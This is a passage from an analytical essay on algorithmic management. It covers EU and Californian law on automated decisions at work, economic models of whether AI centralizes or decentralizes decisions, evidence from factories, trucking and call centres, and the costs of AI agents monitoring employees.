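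The council's legal rights help explain this outcome. They concern surveillance, stress and personal data, and a system can be acceptable on all of these while still changing who understands the work. In many factories that use lean production, a method developed at Toyota, workers help improve the process and may even time the work themselves. Once sensors record every movement, data specialists can do much of that analysis without the workers. Taylor's planning department took over knowledge in a similar way, but this company did not intend to speed anyone up, and its works council had to approve the system.

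Krzywdzinski and colleagues also expect data scientists to weaken the position of middle managers, and they ask whether top managers will know enough to control the technology. Their single case cannot answer that question, and it doesn't show that the works council achieved nothing, because they had no similar company without a council for comparison. They cite an overview by Lippert and co-authors, which found that conventional workplaces generally leave out the most criticized elements of algorithmic management, such as automated sanctions and dismissals. The evidence therefore suggests that workers' representatives find it easier to stop a system from punishing workers than from collecting their knowledge.

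Most workers have less influence than this over the systems they work under. The UNI Europa study found that collective bargaining over algorithmic management was rare, although some agreements existed. A third of the workers surveyed had not noticed their union doing anything about the subject.

### EU law

A law can limit what a system may decide, for example by forbidding an employer to count toilet breaks as idle time. Or it can leave the employer's rule in place but require the employer to notify workers and have a person review the system's decisions. Notice and review help keep humans in charge of the system if the reviewer examines decisions instead of just approving them. They do much less to stop control from moving from workers to the firm, because the reviewer works for the firm and applies its rule.

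Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. Workers can ask for a human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*).

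Whether a person reviews a suspension before or after it takes effect makes a large difference to a worker who lives on the income. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch describe the organization's survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those had later been cleared of wrongdoing. Later review corrected many mistakes, but only after the workers had lost access to the app.

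The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee the systems the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. This addresses the problem of supervisors who let a bad decision stand because they fear blame from above. The directive also limits what the systems can be used for. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use the software in ways that put undue pressure on workers. But a platform can still choose its own pay formula and decide how much weight a customer's rating carries.

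The law also presumes that someone is an employee if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. This rule could prove more important than the others because employees have protections that contractors often lack, such as minimum wages and rules on dismissal, whatever software their employer uses.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it, and that unions feared some of the late countries would use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which the Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with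 the other three. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms cannot yet rely on it. Because of the delay, researchers could compare couriers in the four countries with couriers elsewhere, before and after the rules took effect. They could learn more about the law's effects this way than from any existing survey.

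Platforms already face other laws. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The court objected to the rule the algorithm applied, so human review of its decisions would not have made the penalty lawful. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

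Conventional employers come under the EU's AI Act instead. The Act treats AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or evaluate performance. Employers must tell workers before they use such a system and have competent people oversee it. The Act's clearest limit, in force since February 2025, is a ban on AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment.

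The Act also covers only AI. A program that issues a warning after 30 idle minutes is probably too simple to qualify, because it follows a rule that a person wrote, but it can lead to someone's dismissal just as a machine-learning model can. Data protection law applies to both kinds of software, but as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can handle personal data correctly and still set unreasonable targets.

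The Commission wants to close this gap with a Quality Jobs Act that would include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. Governments and the European Parliament would then have to agree on the text. The Platform Work Directive's deadline came five years after the Commission proposed the directive, and most countries still missed it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to make employers assess risks before they install a system, suspend systems that cause harm, and stay responsible for software they buy from vendors. If the final law keeps the duty to suspend, it would place a real limit on these systems.

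### California's second attempt

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems for discipline and dismissal, and required them to give employees and job applicants written notice about the use of AI in employment decisions, according to National Law Review. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports, and thought the bill's restrictions might deprive employers of a useful way to reward good workers.

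In 2026 the same senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 947, which an analysis for the California State Assembly calls a narrower version of SB 7. The bill became narrower still before Newsom signed it on 30 September. A press release from McNerney's office, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, described a ban on using workers' personal information to predict what they would do. The final law forbids this only when an employer predicts that workers will exercise their legal rights and acts against them for it. It also omits a ban, described in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, on making customer ratings the only or main input to employment decisions.

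GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing and state that a person reviewed the result. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

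The final law's requirement to "corroborate" a system's output is weaker than it seems, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. The reviewer can also use other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The earlier version required an independent investigation whenever a system assisted in a decision. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, advises clients that a manager will need to look at evaluations, files and interviews. That is prudent, but the law lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

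Suppose a warehouse in California used the rules Amazon had on Staten Island in 2019, with a 30-minute threshold for warnings, and a program flagged a worker for 34 idle minutes. The manager could confirm from the scanner log that the gaps added up to 34 minutes and issue the warning. The worker would get a notice and could ask for the data. If the manager learned that the log had missed time spent restocking a station, they would have to discard it, but the threshold would not change.

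Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. It is therefore not enough for the employer to claim that it relied mainly on a supervisor's opinion and only glanced at the system's output.

SB 947 covers much more software than the AI Act. Its definition includes scores and recommendations derived from "data analytics", so a ranking of workers by idle time could qualify even if no AI produced it. But it protects employees, and the final version drops most earlier references to deactivation, so it probably does little for ride-hailing drivers whom companies treat as contractors.

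Other Californian laws set firmer limits. Since 2022, the state has barred warehouse employers from enforcing quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet, even if a manager has reviewed the quota. On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed a law against AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions and another that generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

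### Employers' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of the cost of complying and the possible penalties. The reviews themselves should cost little. If a manager's time costs $40 an hour, a fifteen-minute check costs $10, while the civil penalty is $500 for each violation. Skipping the check therefore saves an employer money only if the chance of a penalty is below 2%. But the same calculation favours a one-minute check over a fifteen-minute one if the Labor Commissioner accepts both.

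The concern about fixed costs is stronger. CDF Labor Law recommends that employers list every tool that scores, ranks or schedules workers, review their vendor contracts and prepare the notices. A company with 50,000 employees can spread that work over many decisions, but a restaurant that dismisses two people a year cannot. SB 947 has no exemption for small employers. But a restaurant that makes its own dismissal decisions and uses software only to record hours should have little to do.

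Critics also argued that the rules covered harmless tools. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Newsom, Californian senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 regulated low-risk software and decisions in which a human already took part. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto of what it called a "sweeping approach". These were reasonable complaints about a bill that required notices for so many tools, although a human who takes part in a decision may simply approve everything. They have less force against SB 947, which requires a notice only after a system has played the main part in disciplining or dismissing someone, and leaves employers free to use software for rosters and bonuses. SHRM, the human resources association, still opposed SB 947, saying it was one of several proposals that did not fully take into account how employers use AI.

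A better argument for leaving decisions to software is that it treats people alike. A supervisor who can cancel a warning can cancel it for friends. The OECD suggests that workers may benefit from more consistent decisions, and American managers in its survey commonly thought the tools reduced bias, though European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Consistency also helps less when the rule is bad. A program that counts every toilet break as idle time will be unfair to everyone who needs more of them. Employers who want consistency could have a second person review the exceptions supervisors make, which would limit favouritism without removing the power to correct a mistake.

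A collective agreement can also exempt employers in California from SB 947 if it explicitly waives the law, sets wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law does not define that protection. A strong union could use the waiver to get limits on quotas or scoring that the legislature did not impose, but a weak one might give up the right to a review in return for a vague promise.

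## The economics of centralizing and decentralizing decisions

Laws like California's restrict how employers may dismiss people, but employers still choose who orders stock, sets rosters and hires staff. Economists studied such choices long before AI. Suppose a café chain is deciding who should order Saturday's pastries. A café's manager may know about a street fair nearby, while headquarters knows what a hundred other cafés want and how much the bakery can make. Software could help either one, so its effect on who decides depends on which it helps more.

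### Why leave a decision to someone on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued against economists who thought a planning board could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. The board would need to know things that only people on the spot know, such as which freight journey will be half empty, or where to find spare stock when deliveries stop. Those people often cannot put what they know into a report, and some of it is out of date within hours. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI has undermined this argument.

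Hayek relied on market prices to coordinate these separate decisions. A café manager who orders too many pastries sees no price rise when another café in the chain runs short, so somebody still has to coordinate the cafés.

In Luis Garicano's model of hierarchies, published in 2000, a worker can either learn to solve a problem, which takes training, or ask someone who knows, which takes up a manager's time. It is most efficient for workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up, as when junior lawyers prepare documents and partners add the expert knowledge. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified version of this model.

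Let z be the share of all types of problem that a worker learns to solve, starting with the most common. Learning every type would cost a, each question takes up h of a manager's time, and a manager costs M. Suppose that common problems come up often enough that the worker has to ask about only (1 − z)² of the cases. The company then pays, for each worker,

a × z + h × (1 − z)² × M.

The first term is the cost of training and the second is the cost of managers. The total is lowest when 1 − z = a / (2 × h × M). The table shows this for invented numbers, with M = 1.

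| Case | Problems that workers solve themselves | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (a = 0.2, h = 0.2) | 75% | 20 |
| Asking becomes cheaper (h = 0.125) | 36% | 12.5 |
| Learning becomes cheaper (a = 0.1) | 94% | 80 |

Bloom and colleagues give two examples. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not ask their governments in time, but their governments took over most of those decisions when communications improved. Nurses, on the other hand, can now diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor, because information has become easier to get.

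Everyone in Garicano's model wants the same outcome, but Aghion and Tirole allow for disagreement. They point out that people have more reason to inform themselves when they expect to get their way. As before, E is the chance that the superior knows enough to judge the options. The subordinate's proposal matters only when the superior is uninformed. If the subordinate gains b when the proposal goes through, the return on learning a little more is (1 − E) × b, which shrinks as the superior becomes better informed.

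In another invented example, b is 1 and the effort needed to reach probability e reduces the subordinate's payoff by e²/2. The subordinate then chooses e = 1 − E. If headquarters knows enough about 10% of decisions, the café manager will know enough about 90%, and at least one of them will be informed 91% of the time. If better reporting raises headquarters' figure to 50%, the manager's falls to 50%, and at least one of them is informed only 75% of the time. Headquarters' figure would have to reach 90% to bring the total back to 91%. Mediocre monitoring can therefore leave a company less well informed than no monitoring would.

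Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior might choose to be overloaded, or give up the formal right to decide, in order to keep subordinates motivated. Cheap software makes it harder for subordinates to believe that a superior will stay too busy to interfere, because a head office that once had no time to look at each café's orders can now look at all of them.

### What factory software did to managers' autonomy

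Bloom and colleagues tested Garicano's reasoning on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers, who did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers. The managers said how much they could spend on equipment without asking headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also said whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided the tasks. The researchers matched about 1,000 firms, with 50 to 5,000 employees, to a commercial database of the technology they used.

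Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems combine a company's data on orders, stocks, production, staff and finance. Plant managers at firms with an ERP system had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than those at similar firms without one. If autonomy follows a bell curve, that difference would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Intranets, measured here by private data lines between a company's sites, reduced plant managers' autonomy by about the same amount. Factory workers who used software for designing and making parts had more say, and their managers supervised more people. Intranets also appeared to reduce workers' say, but that result was not statistically significant.

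Firms that already trust their plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP systems. But firms with ERP systems were also somewhat more likely to have intranets, so a hidden cause would have to explain why the two were associated with opposite changes in autonomy.

Bloom and colleagues also used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP has its headquarters, to estimate the software's effect. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have an ERP system, and distance probably has little other connection with how much plant managers may decide. For SAP's software alone, this method gave an effect of 1.77 standard deviations, about nine times the simple estimate, with a margin of error that included zero. The researchers acknowledge that distance, and the telephone-line prices they used in a similar way for intranets, predict adoption less well than they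 would like. The study is better evidence about the direction of the effects than about their size.

Algorithmic management can either decentralize or centralize decisions. A scheduling program that shows a store manager tomorrow's expected sales makes it easier for her to decide well. If the same program reports every change she makes to headquarters, it also makes it easier for headquarters to overrule her. The company chooses which features to switch on, so the fact that it uses scheduling software doesn't show who makes the decisions.

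What a company measures may also affect how much it delegates. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Canice Prendergast's argument that firms delegate more when they can measure results well, because they can then pay people for results and let them choose their methods. Firms that can watch the work itself have less reason to delegate. Amazon's count of idle minutes measures the work itself, as did the computers that American trucking companies began to install in the late 1980s.

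### Truck computers and the right to refuse a load

Some American truck drivers own their trucks, and others drive company trucks. Owners pay for engine wear, so they have a reason to drive gently. A company driver might prefer to speed and then take a longer break, and companies used to know little more than whether the truck had arrived on time. But an owner can refuse a load, while a company can insist that its truck take the return trip a dispatcher has arranged.

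On-board computers changed this trade-off. The simplest, which cost about $500, recorded speed, braking and fuel use. More expensive ones also reported the truck's location and carried messages. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, expected companies to rely less on owner-drivers once they could check how their employees drove. They used US Census surveys covering 19,308 trucks in 1987, when almost none had such computers, and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1% between the two surveys.

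To test whether computers caused the decline in owner-driving, Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, product, trailer type and distance. The decline was largest in the groups where computers had spread furthest, especially on long trips. They estimate that computers account for between a quarter and a half of the 4.5-percentage-point decline.

The lower estimate comes from only the 426 of 3,676 groups that had both owner-drivers and company drivers in both years. When Baker and Hubbard applied a simpler method to all the groups, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They point out that nearly half the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so the share of owner-drivers in those groups could not fall. That is a good reason to prefer their main method, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

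Fuel use suggests that monitoring changed how people drove. On long trips, company trucks with a simple recorder went 0.29 miles further per gallon than company trucks without a computer. For driver-owned trucks, the difference was only 0.13 miles. The recorders' data also helped mechanics, but that would benefit both groups, so company trucks probably gained more because employees drove more carefully.

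This is fairly good evidence that control shifted from workers to the firm. When a company can verify careful driving, it has less need for the driver to own the truck, and the right to refuse a load belongs to the owner. However, the surveys tracked trucks, not drivers, so they cannot show how many drivers gave up a truck and how many new drivers never bought one.

Location tracking and messaging worked differently. Baker and Hubbard, in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, extended the data to 1997 and studied whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a trucking firm. Features that monitored drivers led more companies to use their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers coordinate trips favoured trucking firms, which are better at finding loads for the return journey. Baker and Hubbard conclude that better monitoring produced larger, more integrated firms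 and better coordination produced smaller ones, but leave open whether this holds in other industries. Drivers did not necessarily gain discretion when a trucking firm took over a job, because that firm also had a dispatcher.

### A headquarters and two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model concerns who should own a business's assets. In their theory, the owner decides whatever a contract leaves open. A headquarters works with two local managers, who each run a café. All three can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They choose who will own the cafés, then make their efforts, then divide the proceeds.

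Headquarters and the two managers divide what they earn by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average of what they add over all the orders in which the group could form. Three people can arrive in six orders. In three of these, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because the two managers cannot do business without headquarters. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the other two, she arrives last. Her reward for a little more effort is therefore half of what the effort is worth when she works alone, plus a sixth of what it is worth when she works with headquarters only, plus a third of what it is worth when all three work together.

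Let P be the value of that extra effort when the manager works with headquarters and one café, and G its value when all three work together. Two numbers then determine the result:

- λ is the gain from joint direction: the manager's effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters directs both cafés as when it has only one.
- α is local autonomy: the share of P that the manager could realize alone with her own café.

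If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager on her own has nothing to work with, and her reward is

G/3 + λP/6.

If she owns her café, it is

G/3 + P/6 + αP/2.

Both rewards include G/3, so the first is larger if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as strong a reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So if that condition holds, central ownership gives everyone more reason to invest, and the business produces more.

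This assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If it cannot, it gains nothing from owning a second café until that café's manager joins too. The first formula then loses the gain from joint direction and becomes G/3 + P/6. Local ownership is then better whenever α is above zero, which is Hayek's conclusion. The table leaves out G/3 and uses λ = 1.4 and P = 60.

| Manager's reward for extra effort | Headquarters owns, but knowledge stays local | Headquarters owns and has the knowledge | Managers own |
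|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| α = 0.3 | 10 | 14 | 19 |

With α = 0.1, λ exceeds the threshold of 1.3, so central ownership is better once the knowledge can move. With α = 0.3, λ falls below the threshold of 1.9, so managers have more reason to invest when they own their cafés. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership could still be better overall if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough to outweigh the effort the managers no longer make.

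The model fits trucking better than it fits most shops. A driver who sells their truck to a company gives up ownership and the right to refuse a load at the same time. A typical store manager never owned the store, so headquarters can take decisions away from her without buying anything, and the model applies to supervisors like her only by analogy.

It also concerns how much the business produces, not how much each person receives. A café manager has less to bargain with if she doesn't own the café, because she can't threaten to leave with it. If she expects headquarters to take over once it knows what she knows, she has a reason to keep quiet, as Taylor's machinists did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig avoid this problem by having all three choose the owner together at the start. In practice, headquarters might use AI to learn much of what she knows from sales records and messages, so keeping quiet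 would protect her less.

### How many cafés headquarters can study

Even if all local knowledge reached headquarters, somebody there would have to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, λ = 1.4 and α = 0.1, headquarters would need to process at least 79 of them. AI makes this easier by increasing K.

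But the formula leaves out the value, under central ownership, of what a manager and headquarters could achieve together at a café that headquarters has not processed. A real company could own all 100 cafés and let managers run the ones it has no time to study. If those cafés did as well under joint work as a single café does in the basic model, processing 26 would be enough to justify central ownership. Central ownership may therefore be worthwhile with less processing than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition suggests, while leaving many decisions with local managers.

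The model also treats headquarters as one decision-maker, whether people or AI do the processing. If executives approve AI's plans for 79 cafés without reading them, real authority passes to whoever sets the AI's goals, as it does when a roster is approved unread. A larger K could give that person more control, or it could leave the executives with a system they no longer understand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition for centralization would be the same in both cases.

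Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect significantly more centralization overall, but they discuss several reasons why some decisions might stay local. People may remain better at reading a customer's face or handling rare situations for which there is little data, although they expect this advantage to shrink. Distance can matter even if AI makes every decision. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. Laws may require a human decision, and people may simply want one from a judge or a doctor. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods, when old data is a poor guide.

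Their most relevant historical evidence comes from the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a program to tell each store when to mix dough, bake, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said that a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan", a view similar to Taylor's. At Walmart, a satellite network sent headquarters each store's sales as they happened, and central managers chose what every store would stock.

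Much of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's other evidence concerns the size of firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% now. This fits the prediction that firms will grow, but it is weak evidence about who makes decisions inside them, since a huge chain can let store managers choose their own stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't discuss the study by Bloom and colleagues, in which one major type of business software was associated with more local autonomy.

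### Knowledge that moves outward

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied to the chapter in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He agrees that AI could centralize power but thinks it could just as well decentralize it. His first reason is that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the local routines are often in a manual, while headquarters has the experience in marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that experience available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

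Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could move outward but think centralization will remain more attractive where λ is high and α is low. This does not fully answer Goldfarb, because knowledge from headquarters would raise α by letting a manager do more alone. With λ = 1.4, their condition for centralization fails once α passes about 0.13. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will increase the gain from joint direction faster than it increases what people can do alone.

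Goldfarb's second reason is that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organizations used to have. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also points to Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which provide payments, logistics and analysis to small sellers who run their own businesses. If platforms can coordinate independent firms this well, firms may get much of the benefit of joint direction without joint ownership.

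These sellers make many decisions that employees cannot, but the marketplace decides how to rank them, what to charge them and when to close their accounts. Uber drivers are in a similar position. A platform can therefore support thousands of independent businesses and still concentrate control over the rules they work under.

His third reason is that AI may spread widely. By 2000, over 90% of large American workplaces used the internet for basic services, and by late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. It has spread much further since then. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Goldfarb expects openly available models and competition between AI developers to limit how much power any one developer can gain.

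People with equally good AI models can still have unequal access to a company's records. A shop assistant and a chief executive may use the same chatbot, but only the chief executive can give it every store's sales and every employee's score. A company can also require its staff to carry scanners, but staff can rarely make the company reveal how it sets their targets. Even if AI makes knowledge equally easy to copy between headquarters and staff, it may remain easier for headquarters to obtain. This gives headquarters an advantage over its employees that it does not have over someone who has left to start a rival.

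Goldfarb recognizes that decentralization could also be harmful, because widely available AI could help people carry out cyberattacks, spread misinformation or build advanced weapons.

### When AI joins the hierarchy

Goldfarb mostly treats AI as a tool for people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs consider AI that can also take a position in a hierarchy like Garicano's. A firm can use computing power to run AI agents that solve problems, including ones for which nobody can write down the rules. If the agents know about as much as the people who previously did routine work, they take over some of that work, more people specialize in the exceptions, and firms become smaller and less decentralized. If the agents know as much as the people who handled exceptions, more people move into routine work, and firms become larger and more decentralized.

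"Decentralized" here means that whoever does the routine work solves more problems without asking for help. Some of those workers may be AI agents, so a firm could become more decentralized while the people in it decide less. A person who does routine work and takes hard questions to an AI might also have less real authority than someone who used to answer those questions for others.

Ide and Talamàs also compare AI that can work alone with AI that can only assist people. AI that can work alone produces more in total and mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. The design of an AI product could therefore affect who gains from it as much as its ability does, as happened with the different features of truck computers.

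### What data would settle the disagreement

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose testing whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralize decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated or give local managers less autonomy. The first test is more useful for studying control inside firms. Researchers could repeat Bloom and colleagues' questions before and after firms adopt AI, asking how much a manager may spend without permission, who hires, and who sets the pace of work. They would need to record separately whether a tool gives local staff better answers and whether it sends local information to headquarters, because a single measure of AI use would mix the two and opposite effects could cancel out.

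The sample would have to be large. Bloom and colleagues barely detected an effect of 0.19 standard deviations in a sample of at most 950 plants. Detecting an effect half that size with the same confidence would take about four times as many plants. Randomizing which branches of a chain get a tool first would help more than a bigger survey, because a company that buys AI may already be planning to reorganize.

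Franchises would be a good test of the claims about ownership. If AI mainly lets headquarters learn what local owners know, chains should start buying back their outlets, starting where outlets depend heavily on one another. If it mainly gives local owners the knowledge that headquarters has, more of them should leave when their contracts end, and their businesses should survive more often than those of owners who left before AI. The first could happen in some industries and the second in others.

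Researchers should also find out who controls a decision after headquarters takes it over. They could ask who at headquarters can explain a sample of the software's choices, then check whether that person can get one changed. Otherwise a survey might count a decision as centralized when it has passed to software that nobody in the company can correct.

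## What changes when AI agents do managers' work

Most of the systems described so far work with numbers, such as scans, star ratings, idle minutes and sales, so people still had to handle excuses, arguments and conversations. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can now handle many of these. An AI agent built on such a model carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a company's email and scheduling programs. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can update customer records, organize a calendar, research a question online and draft a summary in the user's email. Many managers spend part of their week on these tasks.

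The limits of older software protected somebody's discretion. The table uses a call centre as an example.

| What older software could not do | What an agent could do | Whose discretion depended on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages and calls | Search every call for signs that an adviser ignored the script | Advisers, who could ignore it when nobody was listening, and supervisors, who chose which calls to hear |
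| Handle exceptions | Accept that a call ran long because the customer was grieving | Supervisors, who decided what to excuse |
| Give reasons | Tell an adviser why her score fell | Supervisors, who could explain a decision in their own way, or soften it |
| Negotiate | Offer an adviser Friday off if she works on Sunday | Supervisors, who made such deals, and advisers, who could trade favours with them |
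| Break a goal into tasks | Turn "fewer repeat calls" into a training plan and a new roster | Middle managers, who decided what a goal from above meant in practice |

AI agents could reduce supervisors' power most by taking over exceptions, which Amazon's supervisors still controlled after the company took over the standards. An agent can hear excuses at every site and apply one policy, so whoever writes that policy makes decisions that hundreds of supervisors used to make. This might help a worker whose supervisor dislikes her, but hurt one whose supervisor knew her child was sick and might have excused her.

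The reasons an agent gives can also mislead. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a score that a separate program produced, even if it has no information about how that program works. The adviser would still not know what to change.

### What it costs to read everything

Suppose a company wants to read everything its 1,000 employees write at work. Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The amounts of text in the table are assumptions.

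| What the company pays for | Amount per employee | Cost per day for 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emails, chats and documents | 3,000 words, or 4,000 tokens | $32 |
| Reading instructions and earlier notes on the employee | 2,000 tokens | $16 |
| The model's reasoning and new notes | 1,000 tokens | $40 |
| Total | 7,000 tokens | $88 |

A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 200 hours to read the same 3 million words, which is a full day's work for 25 supervisors. At $40 an hour, the reading would cost $8,000 a day, about 90 times as much as the model, and writing notes would add to that. If employees wrote ten times as much, the model would still cost less than $400 a day.

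Almost no company would have hired those 25 readers, so the model mostly gives managers information that nobody had before. Renault didn't extend Taylor's planning system because of the cost, but most companies with 1,000 employees could afford $22,000 a year.

Checking what the model flags costs more than the reading. If it wrongly flagged 20 people a day and a supervisor spent 15 minutes on each, the checks would take five hours and cost $200, more than twice the cost of all the reading. A company that wants to save money will therefore be tempted to cut the checks first.

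Employees who know that a model reads their messages can also discuss sensitive matters in person, and tacit knowledge never gets into an email. The EU's platform work directive and German works councils' approval rights would limit this kind of monitoring in some workplaces.

### Scoring every call

Call centres have long recorded calls, but supervisors could listen to only a few. Armatis' *How Data and AI Are Transforming Quality Management in Contact Centres*, which promotes automated analysis, says that centres typically review 3% to 5% of conversations and that a supervisor may need 15 minutes to assess a five-minute call.

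An adviser who takes 50 calls a day handles about 1,000 a month. If a supervisor assesses a random 4% of them, that is 40 calls and ten hours of work. If the adviser departs from the script in ten of the 1,000 calls because it does not fit the customer's problem, the supervisor has about a one in three chance of hearing at least one of those ten.

A model that scored all 1,000 calls might find all ten. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 990, it would add about 20 mistakes, and two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A supervisor could check all 30 in seven and a half hours, less time than the old sample took. With these checks, the model could make assessment cheaper and fairer, since an adviser's record would no longer depend on which 40 calls the supervisor happened to hear. But a company could also stop paying for the checks and count all 30 flags against the adviser, and in either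 case the adviser could no longer ignore a bad script unnoticed.

Whether supervisors would lose power is less clear. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 people who worked for BT in Britain or for the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Britain and Greece. Many blamed managers more than technology for how monitoring felt. One BT worker said that managers would change which statistics they watched, and others said that some supervisors were lenient about the exact timing of breaks while others were not. Another BT worker had heard from someone senior in human resources that managers who wanted to get rid of a person would find something in the system to use.

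If AI scored every call, such a manager would have far more calls to choose from. This could increase a supervisor's power over advisers while reducing her freedom to disagree with headquarters. The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, so they describe older monitoring, and many of the BT workers belonged to a union. The interviews still give good reason to doubt that software alone determines how strictly a company treats people. One BT supervisor said the pressure came from directors, who changed what mattered every month.

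### Working for an AI manager

Experiments have compared AI managers with human ones, but mostly on short tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early evidence. In an experiment by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people with AI managers and people with human managers did not differ significantly in performance, motivation or how fair they thought the management was. In a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

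Other experiments in the review suggest why people object. Participants felt they had lower status when an algorithm managed them, partly because this implied that their work was simple. They also rated a supportive message as less empathetic when it was labeled as AI-written.

People on Mechanical Turk already take instructions from a website and often finish a task in minutes. They have no prospect of promotion and no colleagues to share experiences with, so the result may not apply to permanent jobs. Performance is also a poor measure of control, because people can work just as well when they have less say.

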